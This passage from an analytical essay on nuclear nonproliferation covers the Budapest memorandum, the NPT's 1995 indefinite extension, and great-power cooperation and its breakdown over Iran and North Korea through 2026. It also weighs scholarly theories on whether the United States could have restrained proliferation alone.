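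On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine, and Ukraine joined the treaty the same day. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American lawyers insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine, like the duty NATO members have to one another. Down To Earth's *Ukraine says no to nukes* (1995) described the deal as largely "run-of-the-mill pledges". The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994) records that Ukraine registered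 the document with the UN in October 2014, seven months after Russia annexed Crimea.

Russia and the United States pressed Ukraine together and shared the burden of compensating it, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, but they did so after the Cold War. Neither could easily have disarmed Ukraine alone. Russia had already tried and failed, and the United States could not take the warheads apart or make fuel for Soviet reactors. The United States also turned down a chance for selective proliferation. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would help keep Russia from attacking it, but American policy did not change.

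Ukraine is imperfect evidence for the theory, for two reasons. Russia was recovering its own weapons from a neighbour it wanted to dominate, so it would have pressed Ukraine whatever the United States did. Ukraine had also never been a spoiler, since it had agreed to give up the weapons before the hardest bargaining started, and most of the argument was about what it would get in return.

The scholar Mariana Budjeryn argues that the NPT limited what Ukraine could demand. Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear-weapon state. If Ukraine had kept the bomb, it would have had no legal status as a nuclear power just when it needed other governments to recognize it as a country. Its diplomats therefore claimed that Ukraine owned the weapons and was entitled to compensation for them, and mostly avoided claiming a right to be a nuclear power. This seems right, and it fits Ukraine's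 conduct better than coercion alone. But the treaty's influence is difficult to separate from American and Russian pressure, because both governments cited the treaty in their demands.

### Why one superpower might do better than two

Before the 1990s, many scholars expected enforcement to be easier with two superpowers, because each could discipline its own bloc and protect its clients, which then had less need of a bomb. Craig and colleagues argue instead that having two superpowers gave reluctant states a way to escape pressure, since a superpower that pushed too hard might drive a useful country towards its rival.

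When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could press its own partners without worrying that they would change sides. States that had relied on Moscow lost their protector, and non-aligned countries could no longer benefit from playing the superpowers against each other. Pakistan lost most of its American aid in 1990, once Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, as this argument would lead us to expect.

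Craig and colleagues also think that unipolarity gave Washington a stronger motive. A single dominant power has little to fear from other countries' conventional forces, but even a small nuclear arsenal can deter it. They compare two official statements of American strategy to show the change. The Reagan administration's statement of January 1987 mentioned the spread of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction three times in 41 pages, while President Bush's of August 1991 mentioned it 31 times in 34 pages.

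The comparison is suggestive, but just before August 1991, in the aftermath of the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Any American government would have written more about proliferation that summer, even if the Soviet Union had not been in decline. Craig and colleagues do have some earlier evidence, such as the export controls on nuclear-capable missiles that the United States and its allies agreed in 1987. But this evidence weakens their case in another way, because it means American priorities had started to change while the world was still bipolar.

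Bell et al. credit American success partly to agreement at home, which the distribution of power does not guarantee. They argue that this agreement made American promises to other countries believable and let officials use all their policy instruments together. In Ukraine, for example, the American money came from a programme sponsored by a Democratic senator, Sam Nunn, and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar.

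### How the treaty became permanent

The treaty's initial twenty-five-year term ended in 1995. Its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all members, including any that did not attend. Only 84 of about 140 members had attended the 1990 review conference. At that turnout, a majority would have required 71 states, or 85 per cent of those attending.

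The United States therefore tried to get as many members as possible to attend. It proposed holding the conference in New York, where more small countries have permanent missions than in Geneva, and the other members agreed in 1993. It also recruited new members who could vote. The Marshall Islands joined in January 1995, and Palau and Micronesia joined on 14 April, three days before the conference opened. The US Department of Energy paid for a Palauan representative's flight. In the end 174 states took part, which was almost the entire membership, so a majority of all members was only slightly more than half of those attending.

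Several governments wanted to keep some leverage over the nuclear powers. Indonesia proposed renewing the treaty every 25 years, Nigeria a single fixed term, and Venezuela five years. American officials dealt with such critics one at a time. Clinton sent what *The New York Times* described as tough messages to Egypt and Mexico. Before the conference, Warren Christopher, by then secretary of state, pointedly mentioned the American-led financial rescue Mexico had just received. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government gave way. The United States also argued that the treaty would simply continue if the conference failed to agree, so its opponents stood to gain little by blocking a decision.

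On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted a stronger system of reviews, a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and principles on disarmament that called for one treaty banning all nuclear tests and another banning the production of material for bombs. Some scholars regard the package as a real compromise. Craig and colleagues consider it a way for the losers to save face, because none of it was enforceable. The record since then mostly supports their view. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and negotiations on bomb material have not begun.

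Their account of the conference as an American victory over "a large majority of the world's states" is less convincing. More than a hundred countries co-sponsored Canada's resolution for indefinite extension before the decision. Some did so under pressure, but many had their own reasons. Italy, which had opposed an unlimited term in the 1960s, now thought the spread of the bomb was more dangerous than the arms race. A South African delegate asked what a country should do if the position it reached on national grounds was also the one Washington wanted. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, admitted there was pressure but denied that the nuclear powers had forced the result. He was working for the American side, though, and would not have felt much of the pressure.

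The political scientist Michal Onderco attributes the result to Washington's many diplomatic, trade and military ties, which let it persuade some countries directly and ask its friends to persuade others. Craig and colleagues accept the facts but attribute this network to American dominance. They also dismiss Russia's support as largely a performance. That goes a little too far, because Russia co-sponsored the Middle East resolution with the United States and Britain, and the Arab states might have insisted on a vote on the extension without some such concession. Still, it is hard to name a government that supported the extension because of pressure from Moscow.

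### Does the theory need two enforcers?

Coe and Vaynman argue that widespread nonproliferation is "only possible if the superpowers collude". If this means that two powers must always enforce it, the 1990s are strong evidence against the claim. Outside the former Soviet Union, most of the visible pressure came from the United States, and more states gave up the nuclear option than in any decade of superpower cooperation.

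Their theory can account for this. Thomas Maddux's introduction in Maddux and Macdonald notes that sharing the burden was only one of the superpowers' reasons to collude. Each also wanted to keep the other from taking advantage of its restraint. After 1991 the United States no longer had Soviet help with enforcement, but it also no longer faced a rival superpower that could arm or shelter the countries it was pressing.

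In the invented example that illustrated the model, two superpowers could stop ten spoilers together, one alone could stop five, and one whose rival protected the targets could stop only two. When the rival disappears, the number of spoilers that can be stopped falls from ten to five if the two had been colluding, but rises from two to five if they had been protecting each other's targets.

In the 1980s the superpowers enforced nonproliferation inconsistently. They agreed on export rules and inspections, but the Soviet Union sold heavy water to Argentina and the United States armed Pakistan. The theory can therefore fit either a collapse or an improvement in enforcement after 1991, depending on which part of that record one emphasises. Coe and Vaynman also published in 2015, when the outcome of the 1990s was already known. For that decade, the reply is closer to an after-the-fact defence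 of the theory than a prediction, even though it uses a motive that was already in their model.

If superpower rivalry had been protecting certain states, those states should have changed most when it ended. Argentina fits this prediction, at least in joining the treaty. Pakistan lost its protection and its American aid but kept its nuclear programme, and Cuba stayed out of the treaty. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and Pakistan followed within weeks, despite American threats of sanctions. In June Russia agreed to build two power reactors in India. Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, but it could still soften the punishment of a long-standing partner. Brazil changed a great deal, although superpower rivalry had not protected its nuclear trade with its main supplier, West Germany, which was an American ally.

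Changes of government explain some of these cases better. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil decided against the bomb, or opened their plants to inspection, under leaders who had replaced a more secretive or military regime. Argentina and Brazil began before the Cold War ended. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders who want foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear programmes that would put both at risk, which fits all three countries. Her argument would also explain why American pressure worked on them, since they wanted things that Washington could give or withhold.

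A new government was not enough by itself to end a nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan returned to civilian rule in 1988, but its army continued the programme. India was a democracy throughout and also kept its programme. Unlike the South American states, India and Pakistan had fought each other several times. The end of the Cold War also helped to produce some of the new governments, including Ukraine's, so domestic change and the loss of a superpower are not entirely separate causes.

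China and France joined without a change of government, which makes them the most useful check on the domestic explanation, but they also gave up the least. Almost all the states that had to give up weapons or admit inspectors to plants they had kept closed to them had new leaders, and the American role was largest where those leaders wanted money, trade or recognition. The reply about a missing rival counts as a prediction only if it also holds in reverse, with American pressure becoming less effective once Russia or China was again willing and able to protect the countries under pressure.

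## 2002–2026: Iran, North Korea and the decline of great-power cooperation

Russia and China first helped the United States punish Iran and North Korea, and later protected both countries. The two cases can therefore be used to test the theory against a decline in great-power cooperation.

### When all three powers voted for sanctions

In October 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The 1994 Agreed Framework, which had frozen North Korea's plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of reactors, then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council a month later, but the Council took no action, mainly because China preferred to negotiate. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions, with China and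 Russia voting in favour.

By the end of 2017 the UN Security Council had unanimously passed ten resolutions that imposed or tightened sanctions on North Korea, but the country had already tested six nuclear bombs. The last few resolutions banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. China's imports from North Korea fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures. China took a risk in agreeing to the sanctions, since it feared that a collapse in North Korea would send refugees across the border.

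In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favour. Both also voted for four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, usually after weakening the drafts. In 2010 Russia suspended an $800 million sale of S-300 air-defence missiles to Iran, although that year's resolution did not strictly require it to. A few weeks before the June vote, the United States had lifted its sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. This looks very much like collusion in Coe and Vaynman's sense, since Russia gave up a sale to a state that the United States was pressing and probably got something in return.

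The heaviest pressure on Iran, however, came from outside the Security Council. In 2012 American financial sanctions and a European embargo cut Iran's oil exports by about half. Russia and China criticised these measures, though China bought less Iranian oil for a while to avoid American penalties.

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran promised that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other governments lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. That December Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. Russia had annexed Crimea sixteen months before the agreement, so cooperation on nonproliferation survived a serious dispute, as it had in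 the early 1980s.

### How the cooperation ended

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to it. Anderson, Bell and Tretter blame polarisation in American politics (*The End of Inhibition?*, 2023). Republican senators had warned Iran in 2015 that a later president could revoke the deal, and President Obama never asked Congress to approve it because he expected to lose.

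Washington wanted harsher terms for Iran when it withdrew from the agreement. It armed and sheltered no one, so the withdrawal was not the kind of betrayal that the collusion theory describes. But the withdrawal gave Russia and China less reason to help, and Iran could turn to them for trade. Anderson and colleagues report that by 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than in 2017, when American sanctions did not apply to those sales. Iran kept to the agreement's limits for about a year after the withdrawal, then began to exceed them. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is technically a short step from the 90 per cent used in bombs.

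According to the Quincy Institute, Russian cooperation faltered after 2018 and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia came to need Iranian drones and North Korean shells for the war, much as the United States had needed Pakistan's supply route into Afghanistan. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea for the first time. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored existing sanctions and had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Three months later Russia and North Korea signed a treaty promising to defend each other.

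These vetoes left in place the existing sanctions on North Korea, which have no expiry date. The United States can veto any attempt to repeal them. The panel's mandate had to be renewed, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing the renewal. In October 2024 the United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team, which publishes reports without the UN's authority.

### Iran since 2025

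The 2015 agreement included a way around Russian and Chinese vetoes, known as *snapback*. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block only the vote to keep them lifted, so it could not stop the sanctions from returning.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days after that. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of United Nations sanctions. Russia and China supported a resolution to extend sanctions relief, but it received only four votes, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 28 September.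 Russia and China say that the Europeans had no right to restore them.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the restored sanctions. They lost the vote 11 to 2 and could not block the discussion with a veto, because vetoes do not apply to procedural questions, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In September they vetoed a one-year extension for the Iran expert panel, as Euronews reported in *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026).

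That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, twenty years after it first did so. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. The table compares the main votes over the two decades.

| Date | Proposal | Russia | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Council | For | For | Passed, 27–3 |
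| 2006–2010 | Four rounds of sanctions on Iran | For | For | Passed |
| 2006–2017 | Ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea | For | For | Passed |
| May 2022 | More sanctions on North Korea | Against | Against | Vetoed |
| March 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel | Against | Abstained | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | Extend sanctions relief for Iran | For | For | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| September 2026 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Council | Against | Against | Passed, 23–3 |
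| September 2026 | Extend the Iran panel | Against | Against | Vetoed |

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the three sites bombed in June 2025. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency cannot check this figure. It uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the approximate amount needed for one bomb. Iran's stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which could be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA also does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

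Iran refuses to let inspections resume until the United States stops threatening further attacks, and Russia and China support this condition. The three governments told the IAEA's board in November that Iran also needed credible assurances that the attacks would not recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, but its account is consistent with Russia's and China's votes. On 17 November, the day before the board met, American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on Qeshm Island in the Gulf.

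Iran's threats to leave the NPT have become more serious. Members of its parliament have submitted a bill to withdraw. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the government to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Withdrawal would need the approval of the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. A former foreign minister, Manuchehr Mottaki, claims that all 290 members of parliament would support leaving if Khamenei agreed. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) also quotes a member of parliament's national security committee who warned that withdrawal would look like a move towards a bomb and could unite other countries against Iran. As of mid-November Iran was still a member and officially maintained that it did not want nuclear weapons.

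### The 2026 review conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. They failed to agree on a document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

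By then, negotiators had removed from the draft the concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Viet called a third failed review conference "disastrous", while the Russian foreign ministry said it was no tragedy. In 1985, by contrast, the Soviet Union had helped the United States to avoid a failed conference. But great powers can evidently cooperate well on a particular country while a review conference fails. In May 2015 the United States blocked agreement at the review conference because of a dispute over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Two months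 later it concluded the Iran agreement with Russia and China. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three recent conferences broke down over a single regional dispute, and argues that review conferences should stop focusing on such disputes. Members' general support for the treaty seems to have survived all three failures.

### Weaker enforcement, but no new nuclear states since 2006

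The voting record supports the theory's prediction that enforcement weakens when great powers stop cooperating. Monitoring of North Korea moved outside the UN, new sanctions became almost impossible to pass, and China's oil purchases reduced the effect of American pressure on Iran. It is harder to show that more states have acquired nuclear weapons as a result.

North Korea is the only country to have become a nuclear power since 1998. It carried out all its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, when Russia and China were voting for every sanctions resolution. No other state has acquired nuclear weapons since that cooperation broke down. If we simply compared the two periods, cooperation would appear to have made proliferation more likely.

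That comparison is unfair to the theory, because the cooperation came too late. China opposed Council action in 2003, when North Korea had left the treaty but not yet tested, and the harshest sanctions came more than a decade later. Building a bomb also takes years, so the effects of the breakdown since 2018 may not have appeared yet. Anderson and colleagues say that the decline in American influence does not mean a wave of new nuclear states is imminent. Many other things affect whether a government wants the bomb.

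Coe and Vaynman think that a successful spoiler encourages others, so North Korea's effect on its neighbours also matters. Twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test, neither South Korea nor Japan has built nuclear weapons, although both could. South Korea has come closer than Japan to considering it. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said the country might have to acquire its own weapons if the threat grew. That April the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more frequent visits by American strategic forces, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. South Korea's later plan for nuclear-powered submarines could give it a reason to enrich uranium, as Brazil's navy had in the 1980s.

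In Europe the debate is mostly about whose weapons should provide protection. According to the Quincy Institute, Poland and Germany have asked for American weapons to be stationed further forward, and France has offered its allies new commitments. An American warhead in Poland would not make Poland a nuclear state, but governments are probably discussing it because they feel less safe than they did twenty years ago.

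Iran is now the most important case for the theory. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. But if Iran did build one, the breakdown in great-power cooperation would be only one possible cause. The United States abandoned the 2015 agreement while Russia and China still supported it, and Iranian politicians now cite the American and Israeli attacks as their reason for wanting a deterrent.

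### Can the great powers cooperate again, and do they need to?

In its January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute argues that the United States, Russia and China can and should cooperate against proliferation. Its case for joint pressure resembles Coe and Vaynman's, but it adds that offers also become more attractive when several powers back them. The brief recommends direct hotlines, talks on limiting all three arsenals and a one-year extension of New START, but the treaty expired a month later.

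Russia and China would also gain from cooperating, according to this argument. If they keep protecting Iran and North Korea, the United States may move weapons closer to Russian and Chinese territory, or its allies may build their own. A South Korean or Japanese bomb would be much worse for China than a North Korean one. The incentive is plausible, because fear of a West German bomb had a similar effect on the Soviet Union in the 1960s. But American allies have been discussing these options for several years, and neither Russia nor China has changed course. Russia may value North Korean shells now more than it fears a Polish or German bomb that might never be built.

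Sceptics in Washington reply that Russia and China have poor records of keeping agreements and enforcing sanctions, so the United States should not restrict itself for their sake. Some evidence suggests it can manage without them. Its European allies restored the UN sanctions on Iran, eleven governments set up a replacement for the North Korea panel, and American promises have helped keep South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. On 13 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that further military action against Iran was unnecessary because American economic pressure was hurting it so much. Anderson and colleagues think that American influence over international finance may last longer than other kinds of American power, though heavy use of sanctions encourages other countries to find ways around it.

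This approach has been expensive and has not revealed where Iran's uranium is. Bombing can destroy a known plant, but the IAEA has lost track of material that it used to check regularly. In the summer of 2026 Bloomberg, citing an IAEA document, reported that the risk of Iran secretly developing a weapon was higher than before the February attacks, according to Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare*. Under the 2015 agreement, inspectors could visit the enrichment plants every day, and Russia took away most of the uranium.

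Allies cannot replace Russia and China as nuclear suppliers either. In a 2023 article, Anderson and colleagues counted 33 exported power reactors begun since 2000. Russia and China supplied nineteen of them and the United States four. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium. Vietnam gave only a non-binding statement of intent, because Russia and Japan, an American ally, were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms.

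## Could the United States have done it alone?

Scholars disagree about whether the United States could have limited the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War without Soviet help. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think it could not. Francis Gavin, Nicholas Miller and Rebecca Davis Gibbons explain the small number of nuclear states mainly by American policy. Eliza Gheorghe thinks the answer depends on how many great powers there are and how intensely they compete. Since 2018 the United States has tried to restrain Iran against growing Russian and Chinese resistance.

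### Gavin's strategies of inhibition

Histories of American foreign policy since 1945 usually name two main aims, containing communism and building an open world economy. Gavin's article *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) adds a third, keeping nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands, and argues that it sometimes conflicted with the other two. According to Leopoldo Nuti's review in Maddux and Macdonald, Gavin sorts the policies that served this aim into legal, coercive and assurance strategies. Legal strategies include the NPT and the test bans. Coercive strategies include sanctions, export controls and threats of force. Assurance strategies are alliances, troops abroad and arms sales.

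Gavin's argument helps explain some otherwise puzzling American policies. Hal Brands mentions two: the United States pursued nuclear superiority even after the Soviet Union could destroy it, and it kept its alliances after the Soviet Union had gone. A country can deter an attack on itself with a modest force that would survive a first strike, but it needs more if it promises to fight a nuclear war for West Germany, because the promise is easier to believe if the country could destroy many Soviet missiles before they were launched. On this reading, the United States built part of its arsenal so that West Germany would not need nuclear weapons of its own.

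The United States could reassure its allies without asking Moscow, but the legal strategies depended on Soviet agreement. A nonproliferation treaty that the whole Soviet bloc refused to join would have been worth much less to West Germany's neighbours, and probably to West Germany.

Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer, suspects that when it suits them politically, people exaggerate how consistent American policy was. In its background papers for the NPT, the Johnson administration claimed that every administration since the war had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It left out Atoms for Peace, the programme under which Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear technology. Roehrlich also quotes Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, who said in 1956 that the aim was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" foreign weapons programmes. Stassen's wording matters because a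 country acting alone has a much better chance of delaying a programme than of preventing it.

### Miller's evidence on sanctions

Miller's theory is narrower than Gavin's and easier to test. In *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders and colleagues discuss, he argues that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. The threat is credible once Congress has passed a law committing the government to punish certain steps towards a bomb, or once the government has imposed sanctions. Miller measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops in the country. He dates the credible threat from 1976, when Congress began to require cuts in aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards.

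In his data, sanctions stopped a weapons programme already under way in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. That low rate doesn't show that sanctions fail overall, because the cases leave out every government that expected sanctions and never started a programme.

Suppose twenty governments want a bomb and fifteen drop the idea because they would lose American aid. The other five go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them all, and one gives up. The sanctions worked in one case out of five, but the policy stopped sixteen of the twenty governments. The five that went ahead had the least to lose, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the other fifteen would have responded.

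Miller therefore examines which countries started weapons programmes, and whether dependence on the United States made more difference after 1976. He finds that dependent states were less likely to pursue the bomb once the threat was credible. The result holds when he accounts for NPT membership, which also lowered the odds of pursuing it. He adds case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. His simplest evidence is that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, whereas several other countries have.

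His theory also explains when sanctions can stop a programme that already exists. They can work if the government did not expect them. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so the American threats surprised them. Sanctions can also work if they hurt more than the government expected, for instance because it prepared only for American sanctions and many other countries joined in. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing the book, says this helps to explain why Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down.

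Iraq and Iran depended little on the United States, so under Miller's theory American sanctions alone should not have swayed them. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, counts both countries, along with Libya and North Korea, as failures of American policy and attributes this to their lack of dependence. Miller's evidence therefore suggests that Washington could deter its clients alone but needed other powers' help with states outside its influence.

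### How much credit belongs to Washington

The United States tightened its rules within a few years of the NPT's entry into force in 1970 and the nuclear exporters' agreement on guidelines in 1975, so a change in behaviour after 1976 could reflect any of the three. Fuhrmann suggests also testing for a break in 1970, but admits that the two periods overlap too much to separate easily.

Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976. But none of the four had ratified the treaty when its programme began, so their behaviour cannot show how well the treaty restrained its members.

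Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the same roundtable, objects that Washington's policy had too many exceptions to count as universal. President Carter, for example, used waivers to keep nuclear fuel going to India after a 1978 law tightened the export rules. His administration also chose to stay quiet in public about a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979, which may have been a nuclear test. Sarkar also thinks American economic troubles in the 1970s weakened Washington's hold over its allies. She concludes that the sanctions laws mostly calmed worried members of Congress.

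Miller acknowledges the exceptions but stands by his conclusion. He lists seven countries, among them Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil, that obtained enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980. He finds no clear case of a European government supplying it after that. This was a large change for countries that had resisted American pressure for years. But the United States was not solely responsible for it, because the Soviet Union had helped write the suppliers' rules and had not undercut them by selling the same technology.

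Coe questions how Miller treats rewards, arguing that a reward for giving up the bomb should work under the same conditions as a sanction, when it is large enough and the government believes its choice determines whether it gets the reward. Coe thinks American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits anyway. Miller answers that he never dismissed rewards, and that a stronger formal alliance might have stopped Pakistan. If he is right, Washington had an unused way to stop the programme without Soviet help, although a firmer promise to defend Pakistan would have damaged American relations with India.

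A country depends less on American arms if someone else will sell it weapons. Egypt switched from Soviet to American weapons in the 1970s, and other countries could have gone the other way. If Moscow had offered aid and protection to every government that Washington threatened, some of the states that Miller counts as dependent would have had an alternative. His statistics reflect how the Soviet Union actually behaved, so they cannot show what American threats would have achieved if Moscow had been trying to defeat them.

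### Gibbons on persuasion

Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) is about why states joined the treaty and the agreements that followed it, rather than why they did not build bombs. She credits decades of patient American diplomacy. As the most powerful state of the nuclear age, the United States could begin with a request and, if that failed, go on to high-level visits, rewards and threats. She expects countries closely tied to the American-led order to join early and with little persuasion, and countries outside it to need much more.

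The ratification dates give her view some support. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, Indonesia in 1979, Egypt in 1981 and Cuba in 2002, which is roughly the order of their closeness to Washington. But Japan took more than six years to ratify after signing, even though American forces protected it. Verdier's statistical work also counts against her view. He found that American aid had little effect on how quickly countries ratified, and that members of the Rio Pact were slower than others.

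Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia were not closely tied to the American-led order, yet all three ratified the treaty in 1969, seven years before Japan. American persuasion does not explain why they joined, whether they did so willingly or because Moscow told them to. Gibbons's account is more convincing for the period after the Cold War, when the United States recruited new members and secured the treaty's indefinite extension.

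### Coe's objection to an American explanation

In his review of *Stopping the Bomb*, Coe complains that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe argues that if the United States had armed a few friends with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have armed its own friends in return, leaving both superpowers worse off. The Soviet Union would also never have helped to enforce a rule that let only America's friends have nuclear weapons, so the United States had to restrain its own side too if it wanted Soviet help.

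American officials worried about such a response. The Johnson and Nixon administrations shared Kennedy's fear that Egypt would turn to Moscow for nuclear help. American officials also feared that a South Korean bomb would lead the Soviet Union or China to give nuclear weapons to North Korea.

In his response at the end of the roundtable, Miller says that the historical evidence does not support Coe and Vaynman's theory. He concentrates on whether it was France's bomb or China's that changed American policy in the 1960s, and leaves readers to compare the two works on the rest. He does not answer Coe's main point, because he does not explain how the United States could have armed its friends without Moscow doing the same.

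The superpowers' conduct after 1968 partly answers this question. Washington tolerated Israel's undeclared bomb from 1969 and Pakistan's programme in the 1980s, and kept selling Britain missiles for its nuclear submarines. Moscow did not respond by giving nuclear weapons to Egypt, Syria or Cuba. After invading Afghanistan, it was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants, according to research by Balazs Szalontai that Nuti cites in Maddux and Macdonald. Moscow was apparently more willing to see an American partner lose its nuclear programme than to help a Soviet partner build one.

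Coe could fairly reply that Washington only tolerated the Israeli and Pakistani bomb programmes. It did not give either country a bomb, and neither openly tested one in those years, so Moscow had less to retaliate against. But if Soviet leaders had come to see nuclear-armed allies as a liability, as Coe and Vaynman argue, they were unlikely to arm one just because Washington had armed one of its own. The threat of Soviet retaliation behind Coe's objection would then have been weak.

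### Does parallel opposition prove coordination?

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. Coe says in Saunders and colleagues that, from the mid-1960s, they found that the United States opposed the bomb in every such state. Their cases include countries that never pursued nuclear weapons but aroused suspicion because they seemed interested or capable. Including them is sensible because a study limited to active weapons programmes would miss the governments that stopped early, which is also why Miller looks beyond the countries that Washington punished.

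Nuti picks out three kinds of collusion for which their article offers evidence. The superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity in other countries, pressed non-nuclear states to accept the treaty, and withheld assistance and reassurance from aspiring nuclear states.

The finding about American policy depends on whether opposition is measured by protests or by the use of leverage. American officials told Israel many times that they opposed an Israeli bomb, but Nixon would not hold back aircraft to prevent one, so measuring by leverage would show very little opposition. Sarkar's complaint that Miller gives American intentions more weight than American actions also applies here.

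Even perfect agreement between the superpowers would not prove that they had coordinated. If each superpower, for its own reasons and regardless of the other's position, opposed nine out of ten countries getting the bomb, they would both oppose it in about 81 cases out of 100 and disagree in only about 18. If they also shared some fears, such as a nuclear war starting in the Middle East, they would agree even more often.

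Miller examined nine allied or non-aligned states that pursued the bomb after 1964, and found that the United States consistently opposed all of them. Coe replied that he and Vaynman had already found this. Miller pointed out that different theories often predict the same thing, so a researcher must also look for predictions that only one of them makes. He is right, and his point applies equally to Coe and Vaynman, because American opposition after 1964 fits their explanation, superpower collusion, as well as Miller's, fear of a chain reaction, and Gavin's, a strategy of inhibition.

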